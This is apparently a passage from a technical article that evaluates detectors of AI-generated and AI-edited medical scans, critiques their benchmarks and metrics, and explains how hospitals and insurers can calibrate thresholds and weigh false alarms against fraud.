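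The last common cue is how easily a diffusion model can rebuild the image. The software adds noise to the image, has the model remove it, and measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the result and the original. DIRE, the best-known version, is based on the hypothesis that diffusion models rebuild generated images more accurately than genuine ones. *Time Step Generating* (2024) notes that the method is slow and depends on the model that does the rebuilding. That dependence is probably a bigger problem for scans, since a model trained on everyday photographs may rebuild genuine and fake scans equally badly.

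### Four designs

Four published detectors represent the main choices. DSKI, from *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025), is designed to cover many types of image, while ESF-CTFD, from *CTForensics*, handles only CT. Back-in-Time Diffusion can be trained without fake images. MedForge-Reasoner, by Chen and colleagues, marks suspicious areas of an image and explains why they were marked.

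| Detector | Images covered | Training images | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSKI | Ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides, MRI, CT, X-ray | Genuine images and fakes from 12 generators | 91.6% accuracy on the same 12 generators |
| ESF-CTFD | CT | Genuine slices and fakes from one generator | 96.0% accuracy on ten generators, nine of them unseen |
| Back-in-Time Diffusion | CT, MRI | Genuine scans only | AUC 0.90 for added tumours, 0.96 for removed ones |
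| MedForge-Reasoner | Chest X-ray, brain MRI, retinal photographs | Genuine images and edits by ten editors | 99.2% accuracy on the same ten editors |

The last column doesn't give a fair ranking of the four, because each team used its own test images, and some tests were much easier than others.

### DSKI: one detector for many types of image

DSKI starts from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions, which converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers that software can compare. It works in three steps:

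1. CLIP converts descriptions such as "a real medical image" and "a fake medical image" into two lists. The detector's basic verdict depends on which of them is closer to the scan's own list.
2. Small added modules, trained on the medical images, adjust how CLIP processes the scan. One branch suppresses the anatomy and responds to odd relationships between neighbouring pixels. The other looks for irregular texture at several sizes.
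3. The software compares the scan with 16 genuine and 16 fake examples. Each example votes with a weight of e^(−α(1 − s)), where s is its similarity to the scan and α is a constant, and the votes are added to the basic verdict.

The third step is useful when a new generator appears, because a user can add a few of its images to the examples without retraining anything.

The researchers built the MedForensics dataset for the project, with 116,000 images, half of them fake. Plain CLIP features reached 70.9% accuracy on it, the added modules raised this to 86.0%, and the comparison with stored examples raised it to 91.6%. Seven other detectors, trained on the same images, averaged between 60.5% and 71.8%.

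The researchers used 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing, so DSKI was trained on fakes from every generator in the test. They ran one test on a generator not used in training, with 1,000 fake wide-angle retinal photographs and 1,000 real ones. Accuracy was 86.6%, and 88.7% after they added a few examples. That is a good result, since the training data included no retinal photographs, but it covers only one generator.

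The genuine images are a bigger worry. The researchers tried to take them from each generator's training data, but some of those datasets were too small. One tissue-slide generator was trained on only 165 images, so nearly all of the 5,000 genuine slides paired with its fakes came from elsewhere. For a breast ultrasound generator, they added genuine images from a nerve ultrasound dataset. A detector could do well on those images by learning to label nerve scans as genuine and breast scans as fake.

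| Type of image | DSKI accuracy | Best rival's accuracy | Genuine images mixed from several collections for one generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 98.9% | 85.7% | Yes |
| Tissue slides | 97.8% | 84.2% | Yes |
| Endoscopy | 91.9% | 80.8% | Yes |
| CT | 92.7% | 74.7% | No |
| MRI | 84.9% | 70.9% | No |
| X-ray | 83.4% | 64.8% | No |

DSKI averages 96.2% on the three types with mixed sources and 87.0% on the other three. The best competing detectors also score higher on the mixed-source types, which suggests that the mixing made those tests easier. Six types are too few to rule out other causes, but 83% to 93% is a safer guide to DSKI's performance than its six-type average of 91.6%.

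The comparison with human experts is also weak. One radiologist, one pathologist and one gastroenterologist scored 68.5% to 74.1%, while DSKI scored 89.8% to 95.8% on the same kinds of image. The paper describes using 50 fake and 50 genuine images of each type. A score on 100 images would be a whole-number percentage, but the pathologist scored 74.1%, so the description is incomplete.

Still, DSKI is the obvious candidate for an insurer or a research archive that receives many types of image and can't maintain a detector for each.

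### ESF-CTFD: trained on one generator, tested on ten

Li, Tan and colleagues trained ESF-CTFD on 23,000 genuine slices from CT-RATE, a public collection of CT scans, and 23,000 fakes from one GAN, HA-GAN. They tested it on 29,990 slices, half genuine and half fakes from four GANs and six diffusion models.

The software shrinks each slice to 128 × 128 pixels, crops it slightly, and makes copies at three sizes. A wavelet transform then separates the smooth part of each copy from its horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail, and the network strengthens the detail. Next, a filter calculates

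y(p₀) = Σ w(pᵢ) · (x(pᵢ) − x(p₀))

where p₀ is a pixel, pᵢ are its neighbours, x is brightness and w are learned weights. In perfectly uniform tissue the result is zero however bright the tissue is, so the filter passes on only local differences. Finally, the network merges the three copies and looks for frequency patterns that span the whole slice. Removing this last component lowered the average accuracy from 96.0% to 82.0%.

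Six other detectors averaged between 62.3% and 86.5%. ESF-CTFD's average includes a score of 100% on HA-GAN, but it is still 95.6% without that generator. This test is much harder than DSKI's, and the result is impressive at first sight.

However, the detector could have learned to recognise CT-RATE instead of signs of fabrication, because all the genuine slices came from that dataset and most of the fakes came from generators built on other data. HA-GAN dates from 2022, before CT-RATE was published, so even the training set's real and fake slices reflected different scans.

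The results for two of the generators suggest that the collections do differ. These fakes came from Grabovski and colleagues' test set, and each was a real scan with a tumour added or removed. Most of each slice was genuine, so an ordinary network trained on wholly generated slices should have performed close to chance. Instead, one of the rivals, a standard ResNet-50, separated almost all the edited slices from almost all the CT-RATE slices, but rated the edited ones as more genuine. It's hard to see how the edits could have caused this, but a difference between the two collections would easily explain it.

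ESF-CTFD classified most of these slices correctly, with 89.8% accuracy on edits by CT-GAN and 91.1% on edits by Stable Diffusion. It is unclear whether the detector was responding to the edits themselves. If the slices were the usual 512 pixels across, CT-GAN's 32-pixel cube would be only eight pixels across after the software shrank the image. Testing the detector on unedited scans from the same source would settle this, but Li, Tan and colleagues don't report doing so.

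The strongest evidence for ESF-CTFD comes from tests on fakes made by a generator called GenerateCT. GenerateCT's developers largely overlap with the team behind CT-RATE, so its fakes and the genuine slices probably have a common origin. ESF-CTFD scored 99.95% on this test, while five of its six rivals scored between 50.0% and 51.6%, about the same as guessing.

The researchers also tested the detector on images they had blurred, cropped, compressed or added noise to, and its accuracy fell by an average of only 0.99 percentage points. But they changed each image with a probability of 50%, so about half of the images in each test were untouched. Noise lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 93.4% overall, so the drop on the noisy images was about five points.

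### When average precision and accuracy disagree

ESF-CTFD has an accuracy of 80.75% and an average precision of 99.91% on fakes from the generator MedSyn, both calculated from the same scores on the same 4,000 slices.

To calculate average precision, an evaluator lists the images from the highest score to the lowest, works out at each fake what share of the images so far are fake, and averages those shares. Like the AUC, average precision depends only on the ranking, and it is 100% if every fake scores higher than every genuine image. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, which was 0.5 here.

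Suppose four fakes score 0.90, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and four genuine slices score 0.10 or less. The average precision is 100%, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses three fakes and is 62.5% accurate. At a threshold of 0.2 it would classify all eight correctly.

MedSyn's fakes seem to have had this problem. The detector's accuracy of 80.75% means it made 770 errors. It made none with four other generators, including on their genuine slices, which also came from CT-RATE. So almost all of the 770 errors were probably missed fakes, or about 38% of the 2,000 in the test. The high average precision shows that a lower threshold would have caught nearly all of them, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold. A user who installs the detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss about 38% of such fakes.

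The gap between accuracy and average precision also affects comparisons between detectors. ESF-CTFD beat its closest rival by 9.5 points in accuracy but only 1.1 in average precision, so much of its lead may come from a threshold that happened to suit the test images. Of two other rivals, NPR has the higher average precision (96.5% to 95.9%) and FerretNet the higher accuracy (78.9% to 73.2%). NPR is probably the better choice of the two for a buyer who can adjust the threshold.

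DSKI shows the opposite, rarer pattern on ultrasound, where its accuracy (98.9%) is higher than its average precision (93.4%). If both figures are right, a few genuine ultrasounds must have scored higher than nearly all the fakes. Moving the threshold can't fix that, because any threshold high enough to clear those scans would also miss almost every fake.

### Back-in-Time Diffusion: no fakes needed

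Both detectors above need fakes for training, and developers can only collect fakes from generators that already exist. Grabovski and colleagues avoided this by training a diffusion model on genuine scans alone. To test a suspicious scan, the software treats it as if it were slightly noisy and uses the model to remove the noise. The more the scan departs from what the model learned, the higher its anomaly score.

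This is the opposite of DIRE, where a small difference between an image and its reconstruction suggests a fake because the model resembles the forger's generator and rebuilds fakes easily. Here a large difference suggests a fake because the model has learned genuine anatomy and scanner noise.

One or very few cleaning steps worked best. In MRI, more steps removed the suspicious tumour but also blurred the rest of the scan, which made it harder to tell whether the tumour fitted its surroundings.

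The researchers tested the method on scans in which CT-GAN or Stable Diffusion had added or removed tumours. Its average AUC was 0.90 for added tumours and 0.96 for removed ones, compared with 0.79 and 0.91 for the next best method that needs no labelled fakes. Grabovski and colleagues reported the same figures in the 2025 journal version.

The 0.96 can't include every test, because the AUC was only 0.55, close to chance, on CT scans from which CT-GAN had removed a tumour. Even if the method had been perfect on the other two sets of removals, the average of all three would have been 0.85. Grabovski and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tried did poorly on these scans. Radiologists also did poorly on them in the original CT-GAN study, even after a warning.

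In MRI, large forged tumours were slightly harder to detect than small ones. The researchers found that Stable Diffusion changed more of the image when the tumour was large, which left less genuine tissue for comparison. The method may therefore do worse on wholly generated scans, which contain no genuine tissue. The researchers didn't test these. Like other methods that score how unusual an image is, it may also flag genuine scans from a new scanner.

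It suits a hospital that has plenty of its own genuine scans and worries about local edits by tools that nobody has catalogued yet.

### MedForge-Reasoner: locating and explaining an edit

Chen and colleagues built MedForge-90K from 30,000 genuine images, 30,000 with a lesion added and 30,000 with one removed. The edits cover 19 diseases and come from ten text-guided editors, including Nano Banana, GPT-Image and several versions of Stable Diffusion. These editors are much closer to what a fraudster would use today than the GANs used to make older collections.

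Each edited image has a box around the altered area, which the researchers found by subtracting the original from the edited version. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote an explanation for each image, using the box and a guideline that doctors helped write. The guideline covers texture, anatomy and medical logic, such as whether a large brain tumour pushes the surrounding tissue aside as a real one would.

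The detector is an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. It first learned to copy the format of these examples, giving the box, then the reasoning, then the verdict. A second round of training rewarded it for a correct verdict, for the right format, and for covering the altered area with its box. The measure of coverage was

C = (altered area inside the predicted box) / (whole altered area)

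The detector classified 99.23% of 30,000 test images correctly. It missed 140 of the 20,000 edited images and wrongly flagged 89 of the 10,000 genuine ones, 55 of which were photographs of healthy retinas. The best competing model reached 91.6%. However, Chen and Feng (2026) report in *MedForge-RSI* that the same detector wrongly rejected 40% of authentic scans in a later test under conditions closer to real use.

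Chen and colleagues also trained a version without any images from four of the ten editors. It scored 93.94% on a test set that still included edits by the other six. If its accuracy on those six stayed at about 99.2%, it must have been right on only about 88% of the lesions the four new editors added and 86% of those they removed. Two of the four are also closely related to editors in the training set, which included other versions of Stable Diffusion.

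The predicted box is often loose. A standard measure of overlap divides the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area they cover. The average score was 0.32, about what a box would get if it contained the whole edit but was 1.8 times as wide and as tall as the true box. Half of the boxes scored 0.25 or less. Chen and colleagues point out that the coverage reward doesn't penalise oversized boxes, but the model didn't simply mark the whole image. Doing so would have scored only about 0.05, because the average edit covers around 5% of the picture.

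A plain version that outputs only "real" or "fake" was slightly more accurate than the full version, at 99.42%, so the explanations are for the reader's benefit and don't improve the verdict. They can also be wrong when the verdict is right. A version that learned to explain without marking a location was 99.31% accurate, but another AI model rated the quality of its explanations 54 out of 100, compared with 90 for the full version.

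Two human annotators scored the detectors' explanations for 100 images that every detector had judged correctly. MedForge-Reasoner averaged 73, slightly below the 76 of Qwen3-VL-Plus, a general model. Qwen3-VL-Plus judged only 56% of the full test set correctly, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that a detector works.

A claims investigator may still prefer MedForge-Reasoner to a slightly more accurate detector that gives no explanations, because she can compare the area it marks with the patient's earlier scans.

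### How test sets flatter detectors

Researchers who work on everyday photographs have documented these problems in more detail. In a collection of faces described in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), all the real images had one set of JPEG compression settings and all the generated ones had another. Software could therefore sort them perfectly by reading the start of each file, without looking at any pixels. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 on this collection, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of that score came from the difference in compression.

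Differences like this arise easily because people usually store photographs as JPEG and AI images as PNG, which is lossless. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists image size, shape, subject matter and earlier processing as other giveaways. A detector that has learned such a shortcut can fail badly on images without it. According to *BIAS-ID* (2026), a biased detector's verdict may depend mainly on how heavily the image is compressed.

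Differences in how images were saved can make a detector seem to work better on compressed images. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector based on reconstruction seemed to improve when the researchers compressed the images, partly because the genuine images in the benchmark were already JPEGs. When they saved every image in the same way, the improvement halved, and nearly all of the rest came from one old generator.

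Simple measurements can expose a similar problem in chest X-rays. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, a small classifier using only six basic statistics of brightness and frequency caught 60.3% of the fakes from one generator and 55.6% from another, while wrongly flagging 2.2% of the genuine X-rays. The researchers take this as a sign that the collections differ in ways that have little to do with forgery.

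MedForge-90K has a subtler weakness. Many text-guided editors redraw the whole picture, even for a small change. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) presents evidence that detectors of locally edited photographs rely on the traces this redrawing leaves across the image. A detector might therefore correctly flag an edited X-ray without noticing the false tumour, which would fit MedForge-Reasoner's loose boxes. It would also flag a genuine scan that someone had put through such an editor to remove a label, and it could miss a forgery made by pasting only the edited patch back into the original.

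The extra tests in the MedForge paper have a related flaw. Two of the four outside collections contained only fakes, so Chen and colleagues added genuine X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The detector had trained on genuine X-rays from the same source, so it had already learned to accept images like these.

The usual remedy is to make the fakes from the genuine images, for example by passing each one through an autoencoder, so that both sets have the same subjects, sizes and formats. This removes the known shortcuts, but *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) warns that detectors can still rely on unknown ones.

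A buyer can check for most of these problems before trusting a published figure:

1. Try to separate the genuine and fake test images by file format, size and compression settings alone.
2. Train a very simple classifier on a few statistics such as average brightness. If it does well, the test is too easy.
3. Run the detector on unedited scans from the collection that the forger started from. A detector that flags these has learned the collection.
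4. Ask an editor to make a harmless change to some genuine scans, and see whether the detector flags them too.

### Matching the detector to the threat

An insurer that receives X-rays with fractures or tumours added by a chatbot needs a detector trained on such edits, and MedForge-Reasoner is the only one of the four that fits. For entirely generated CT scans, ESF-CTFD has the best evidence of working on unseen generators, mainly because of its result on GenerateCT. DSKI covers ultrasound, endoscopy and tissue slides, which the other three don't.

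There is no good evidence that any of the four can detect the fake that worries hospitals most, a CT scan from which a cancer has been removed. Back-in-Time Diffusion performed close to chance on tumours removed by CT-GAN. ESF-CTFD's results on CT-GAN don't separate removed tumours from added ones, and may reflect where the scans came from rather than signs of tampering. MedForge-Reasoner was accurate on removed lesions, but its training images included no CT scans.

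## Setting the detector's threshold and checking it on local scans

Leaving a detector's threshold at the usual 0.5 can be costly, as the MedSyn fakes that ESF-CTFD missed showed.

Genuine scans are enough to set a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, and they are much easier to get than fakes. Fakes are also a poor basis for choosing the threshold, because the next forger may use a generator that nobody has tested.

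### A threshold from genuine scans alone

The user sets aside n genuine scans that the developers did not train on, runs the detector on them and keeps the scores s₁ to sₙ. These scans are the calibration set. When a new scan x arrives with score s(x), where higher means more suspicious, the software calculates

p(x) = (1 + the number of calibration scans with sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the scan if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the false-alarm rate the user will accept. The value p(x) is called a conformal p-value. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies how to use these values to detect outliers.

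p(x) is roughly the share of genuine scans that look at least as suspicious as the new one. If 29 of 999 calibration scans score as high as the new scan or higher, p(x) is 30/1,000, or 3%. A user who accepts 5% false alarms would flag the scan. The 3% is not the chance that the scan is genuine, because that also depends on the share of incoming scans that are fake, which the formula leaves out.

With 19 calibration scans and one new genuine scan that is just like them, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new scan scores highest one time in 20, and only then is p(x) as low as 1/20. Flagging at 5% therefore raises a false alarm on 5% of genuine scans, however good the detector is, but a useless detector would catch only 5% of the fakes.

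With 18 calibration scans, the lowest possible p(x) is 1/19, or 5.3%, so a user who wanted a 5% rate would never flag anything. A 1% rate needs at least 99 calibration scans.

The method assumes that the calibration scans and the new genuine scans are exchangeable, meaning that any order of their scores is equally likely. In practice, the new scans have to come from the same mix of patients, scanners and file handling as the calibration set. The developer must also finish the detector before the user calibrates it.

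Even then, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn. Bates and colleagues warn that users with an "unlucky" set can have too many false alarms for as long as they use it. With 100 calibration scans, the long-run false-alarm rate at one hospital could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.9%, and with 3,000, from roughly 4% to 6%. They propose a stricter version of p(x) that keeps false alarms within the intended limit for a chosen share of users, such as 90%, but catches fewer fakes.

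### A test on chest X-rays

Shahriyar and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*. They imagined using it to keep generated images submitted as real examinations out of a research archive. Their detector uses DINOv3, a large network pretrained on images from the web, to reduce each X-ray to a list of features. They trained a linear classifier on these features to distinguish 1,500 genuine X-rays in NIH-CXR14 from 1,500 fakes attributed to Cheff, a diffusion model.

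Another 3,000 genuine X-rays from NIH-CXR14 formed the calibration set. The researchers tested the detector on 2,297 genuine X-rays from other patients in that collection and on 5,000 fakes from SynthCheX, made by a generator that was new to the detector. They also tested it at the same threshold on 957 genuine X-rays from Open-I, a collection from Indiana University.

| Target false-alarm rate | Genuine NIH-CXR14 scans flagged | SynthCheX fakes caught | Genuine Open-I scans flagged |
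|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 (1.1%) | 4,339 (86.8%) | 374 (39.1%) |
| 5% | 110 (4.8%) | 4,677 (93.5%) | 568 (59.4%) |
| 10% | 200 (8.7%) | 4,780 (95.6%) | 663 (69.3%) |

On NIH-CXR14, the false-alarm rates were close to their targets, and the detector caught most fakes from an unseen generator. On Open-I, the threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate flagged more than half of the genuine X-rays. This doesn't contradict the theory, which covers only scans that resemble the calibration set. The detector evidently scores Open-I's scans very differently.

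The researchers built several other detectors on the same training images. These are their results at the 5% target:

| What the detector measures | Genuine NIH-CXR14 scans flagged | SynthCheX fakes caught | Genuine Open-I scans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 features of the whole image | 4.8% | 93.5% | 59.4% |
| DINOv3 features averaged over small patches | 5.4% | 88.1% | 30.5% |
| Features from the image encoder of MedGemma, Google's medical model | 4.7% | 93.5% | 15.9% |
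| Six brightness and frequency statistics | 2.2% | 55.6% | 2.8% |

A buyer comparing the whole-image DINOv3 detector with the MedGemma detector on the NIH and SynthCheX images would have seen no clear difference, but on the other collection the DINOv3 detector raised almost four times as many false alarms.

Recalibrating on Open-I would probably have worked for the MedGemma detector. Its threshold for a 1% false-positive target flagged 6.4% of the genuine Open-I scans and still caught 84.2% of the SynthCheX fakes. Recalibrating could only partly fix the DINOv3 detector, because the three thresholds in the first table imply that its AUC for SynthCheX fakes against genuine Open-I scans is at most 0.93, compared with 0.985 against NIH-CXR14.

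An overall false-alarm rate can also hide differences between patients. The MedGemma detector flagged 9.8% of the genuine NIH-CXR14 scans with a reported finding, about four times the 2.4% it flagged among genuine scans with no reported finding. The gap was smaller for the DINOv3 detector, which flagged 5.5% and 4.5%.

A detector trained only on Cheff images missed 311 of the 5,000 SynthCheX fakes, and one trained only on SynthCheX images missed 114 of the 1,000 Cheff fakes. A detector trained on both caught all 6,000, but its training set included images from each generator, so it is unknown how much adding a second generator would help against a third.

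### Adding a quality check

The imagined archive also rejects X-rays of poor technical quality, using MedGemma's ratings. The DINOv3 detector missed 323 of the 5,000 SynthCheX fakes, and the quality check stopped 171 of these, so 152 passed both checks. Together, the two checks excluded 662 of the 2,297 genuine X-rays (28.8%), including 552 that the detector had passed. An archive may want to exclude blurred scans anyway, but using the quality check to stop fakes means losing many genuine X-rays.

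A forger might choose which fakes to submit. The researchers simulated this with Qwen3.8-27B, a general vision-language model, which rated a pool of 1,000 fakes for quality and picked the best 20. The forger had no access to the archive's detector or its quality ratings. Compared with picking at random, this raised the number that passed the quality check from 12 of 20 to 19 for Cheff, and from 8 to 17 for SynthCheX.

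Choosing fakes by Qwen's ratings did not help them pass both checks. No Cheff image passed under any selection method. Two of 20 SynthCheX images passed when picked at random, one of 20 when picked for quality, and two of 20 when picked mainly for looking like a real examination. With so few images, the true pass rate for a result of 2 in 20 could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate advantage. The result is still plausible because Qwen rated how the X-rays looked, and the detector responds to something else. Fakes with perfect quality ratings had detector scores from almost 0 to almost 1.

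### Threshold drift and ranking loss

Hospitals and insurers routinely compress and resize images, which can hurt a detector's performance in two ways that need different remedies. Suppose four genuine scans score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, four fakes score 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and the detector flags any scan scoring above 0.10 as fake. It classifies all eight correctly.

Compression might cause threshold drift by adding 0.20 to every score. All four genuine scans would then score above the 0.10 threshold and raise false alarms. Every fake would still score higher than every genuine scan, so raising the threshold to 0.27 would restore perfect results.

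Compression might instead leave the fakes' scores unchanged and move the genuine scans to 0.21, 0.24, 0.35 and 0.45. The AUC then falls from 1 to 0.81, and any threshold high enough to classify all the genuine scans as genuine misses two of the four fakes. This is ranking loss, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

Shahriyar and colleagues measured both effects by processing 1,000 genuine NIH-CXR14 scans and 1,000 SynthCheX fakes in 13 ways. They compared the original threshold with one recalculated from genuine scans processed the same way. They also trained a new detector on five versions of each image, including one compressed and one shrunk. Each cell gives the number of genuine scans flagged, then the number of fakes caught.

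| Processing | Original threshold | Recalibrated | New detector, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 / 954 | 45 / 954 | 43 / 940 |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 503 / 988 | 36 / 907 | 37 / 937 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 820 / 987 | 65 / 486 | 41 / 906 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 950 / 998 | 68 / 355 | 52 / 845 |
| Shrunk to 128 pixels and enlarged again | 807 / 978 | 117 / 595 | 48 / 886 |

With the original threshold, the detector catches more compressed fakes than untouched ones, but only because compression makes it flag nearly everything. Even very light JPEG compression (quality 95) made it flag half of the genuine scans.

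Recalibration corrected the drift, cutting false alarms at quality 75 from 820 to 65. But the detector then caught fewer than half of the fakes, because processing had also made it worse at ranking fakes above real images. Before recalibration, the large number of flags had hidden this problem. The AUC fell from 0.987 on unprocessed images to 0.841 at quality 75 and 0.828 after shrinking to 128 pixels. Training on processed images recovered most of the loss, even at quality 50, which was not among the five versions.

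The exception was the shrinking step, after which the recalibrated threshold still flagged 117 genuine scans instead of about 50, far more than chance would explain. The calibration scans came from the collection's training pool and the test scans from its official test patients, and shrinking may bring out some difference between the two groups. A threshold can therefore miss its target false-alarm rate even when it is calibrated on scans from the same collection, processed the same way.

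A single threshold for all kinds of processing also works badly. When the researchers calibrated the new detector on a mixture of the five versions, it flagged 614 of 1,000 genuine scans at quality 50. Even after the extra training, the new detector still flagged 51.5% of the scans in Open-I, a different collection.

Drift can also change the fakes' scores while the genuine images' scores stay the same. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, found that detectors of ordinary generated pictures tend to classify fakes from new generators as real. They assume that a new generator shifts its fakes' logits by a roughly constant amount, so adding one number to every logit should correct the decision boundary. This greatly improved accuracy on several benchmarks without retraining.

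The MedSyn fakes that ESF-CTFD missed look like a case of this. But the correction requires a sample of the images the detector will be used on, including enough fakes to show where their scores fall. A hospital that receives one fake in a thousand scans always has genuine scans but not enough fakes for such a sample.

### MedForge-Reasoner outside its original test

MedForge-Reasoner was 99.2% accurate in its original test but did much worse when Chen and Feng retested it in *MedForge-RSI*. It rejected 40% of authentic scans, and it was only 77% accurate on images from a generator family they had kept out of the other tests and 59% accurate on images degraded by resizing, printing and recompression.

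The 40% figure comes from only 100 genuine images. In a larger test of 1,000 genuine images, the detector rejected 46%, and 78% after the files were compressed and blurred to simulate printing.

The detector's 77% accuracy may have little to do with the new generator. Its accuracy on familiar generators was 79.5% in a test of the same size, a difference of five images out of 200. If it accepted 60% of the genuine scans in both tests, it caught about 94% of the new generator's fakes, and most of its errors were false alarms.

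The detector's poor results on undegraded images from familiar generators are puzzling. The larger test drew these images from the same held-out part of the MedForge-90K collection as the original test, yet false alarms rose from below 1% to 46%, which is too big a difference to be chance. Something in the set-up must have differed, such as the software, the instructions or the preparation of the images. A published result for the same model may not carry over, so buyers should test the system as installed.

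Chen and Feng then tried to improve the detector without changing its weights. In each of 20 rounds, it classified 40 labelled images, reviewed its errors, and proposed short written reminders for itself and small programs that measure features such as noise. The system kept a proposal only if it passed a check on separate labelled images. The table shows the best version's results on the larger test. The figures for fakes caught before adaptation are calculated from the other two columns.

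| Test images | Genuine accepted | Fakes caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undegraded, before adaptation | 53.8% | 99.2% | 76.5% |
| Undegraded, after adaptation | 89.3% | 86.4% | 87.9% |
| Degraded, before adaptation | 22.1% | 95.9% | 59.0% |
| Degraded, after adaptation | 58.8% | 82.2% | 70.5% |

The adapted detector accepts many more genuine scans but misses more fakes, and a higher threshold would have the same effects. MedForge-Reasoner gives a verdict in words instead of a score, so its users have no threshold to adjust, and adaptation may partly be an indirect substitute for raising one. Even after adaptation, the detector rejected 41% of degraded genuine scans.

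The gains also depended on luck. Chen and Feng compared 49 configurations. The one with the highest single result (87.0%) averaged 79.3% over three runs with different learning images, no better than the unadapted detector's 79.5%. The version in the table did better, averaging 84.0% over two runs. In another batch of runs, a small programming error made the program accept every proposed change, and the configuration that otherwise reached 87.0% ended at 69.5%.

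Each configuration was trained on 800 labelled images, half of them fakes. A hospital has few or no confirmed fakes, so it would have to make them.

### Checking a detector before relying on it

A hospital, insurer or archive can find most of these problems with its own scans:

1. Collect recent genuine scans whose origin the staff can confirm, covering every scanner, type of view and ward. Take one scan per patient, because scans of the same person tend to score alike. An insurer can use a sample of past claims that it has confirmed with the clinics.
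2. Run 50 of them at the vendor's threshold. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, the detector should flag two or three, and it would flag eight or more less than once in 100 such tests. At the rate found on Open-I, it would flag about 30.
3. If the detector passes, calibrate it on part of the full set and measure false alarms on the rest. With 2,000 scans for measurement, the margin of error around 5% is about one percentage point. Break the result down by scanner, view and diagnosis. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), which sets its threshold from 5,000 authentic images in the same way, also checks false alarms separately for each source.
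4. Repeat this for each route by which scans arrive, such as direct transfer from the archive, JPEG upload and screenshot, and keep a separate threshold for each.
5. Send fakes from several generators through the same routes. Without this step, a recalibrated detector could keep its 5% false-alarm rate on compressed scans while missing half of the fakes, and nobody would notice.
6. Watch the share of scans flagged each week. With 2,000 genuine scans and a 5% rate, the weekly count should usually stay between about 80 and 120. A sudden rise is more likely to come from a new scanner or a software update than from a wave of forgeries, and is a reason to recalibrate.

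### How many flags are right

Even a well-calibrated detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. If a share π of the scans are fake, the detector catches a share d of the fakes and its false-alarm rate is f, then

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 100,000 scans arrive and the detector catches 93.5% of the fakes, as Shahriyar and colleagues' detector did on SynthCheX. The false-alarm rates below are from the same detector on NIH-CXR14 and Open-I.

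| Fakes among 100,000 scans | False-alarm rate | Fakes flagged | Genuine scans flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8% | 94 | 4,795 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 94 | 59,341 | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 9,350 | 4,320 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 59.4% | 9,350 | 53,460 | 15% |

The 10,000 fakes are a hypothetical figure for a claims office that forgers target. Nobody has measured a forgery rate that high, and insurers' accounts so far don't suggest one.

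A flag multiplies the odds that a scan is fake by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, this factor is about 19, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into roughly 1 to 51. At 59.4%, it is 1.6, so a flag barely changes the odds.

Out of 100 fakes, the stricter threshold for a 1% target would catch 87 instead of 94, and it would cut the number of genuine scans flagged from 4,795 to about 1,130. About 7% of flagged scans would then be fake. Missing seven more fakes to avoid more than 3,600 false alarms is probably a good trade for a hospital.

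The AUC doesn't reflect any of this, because it doesn't depend on how common fakes are. *Fusion Under Component Failure* gives an example from photographs. If 1% of images are fake, only 13% of the images flagged by a combination of detectors would be fake, compared with 57% for one detector alone, because the combination has 9.4 times as many false alarms.

Some users would prefer to limit the share of wrong flags directly. When many scans share one calibration set, their p-values are not independent (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), which can invalidate some statistical methods. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the share of wrong flags, on average, at or below a chosen level q. The procedure sorts the p-values of all m scans from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kq/m, and flags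 the k scans with the lowest p-values.

With 3,000 calibration scans, the lowest possible p-value is 1/3,001. To keep wrong flags to 10% of all flags when screening 100,000 scans, the procedure needs at least 334 scans that look more suspicious than every calibration scan. A hospital with 100 fakes would typically have at most about 133 such scans, the 100 fakes plus about 33 genuine scans that score that high by chance, so the procedure would flag nothing. A much larger calibration set would help, but only if the fakes stand out from even the most unusual genuine scans.

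### When screening is worth doing

A flag that is probably wrong can still be worth checking if the check costs much less than the fraud it might prevent. With 100 fakes and a 4.8% false-alarm rate, staff check about 52 scans for every fake they find. If each check costs $20 in staff time, screening saves money when a fake would otherwise do more than about $1,050 of damage. With 10,000 fakes and the same false-alarm rate, the break-even point is about $29. With 100 fakes and a 59.4% false-alarm rate, it is about $12,700.

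By this calculation, a hospital might find screening worthwhile even though 98% of its flags are wrong, because a forged tumour can lead to an operation. But the calculation assumes that 100 fakes arrive. If none do, staff spend about 800 hours checking roughly 4,800 genuine scans, at ten minutes each, without finding a fake. The calculation also leaves out the harm that false suspicion does to patients and clinics.

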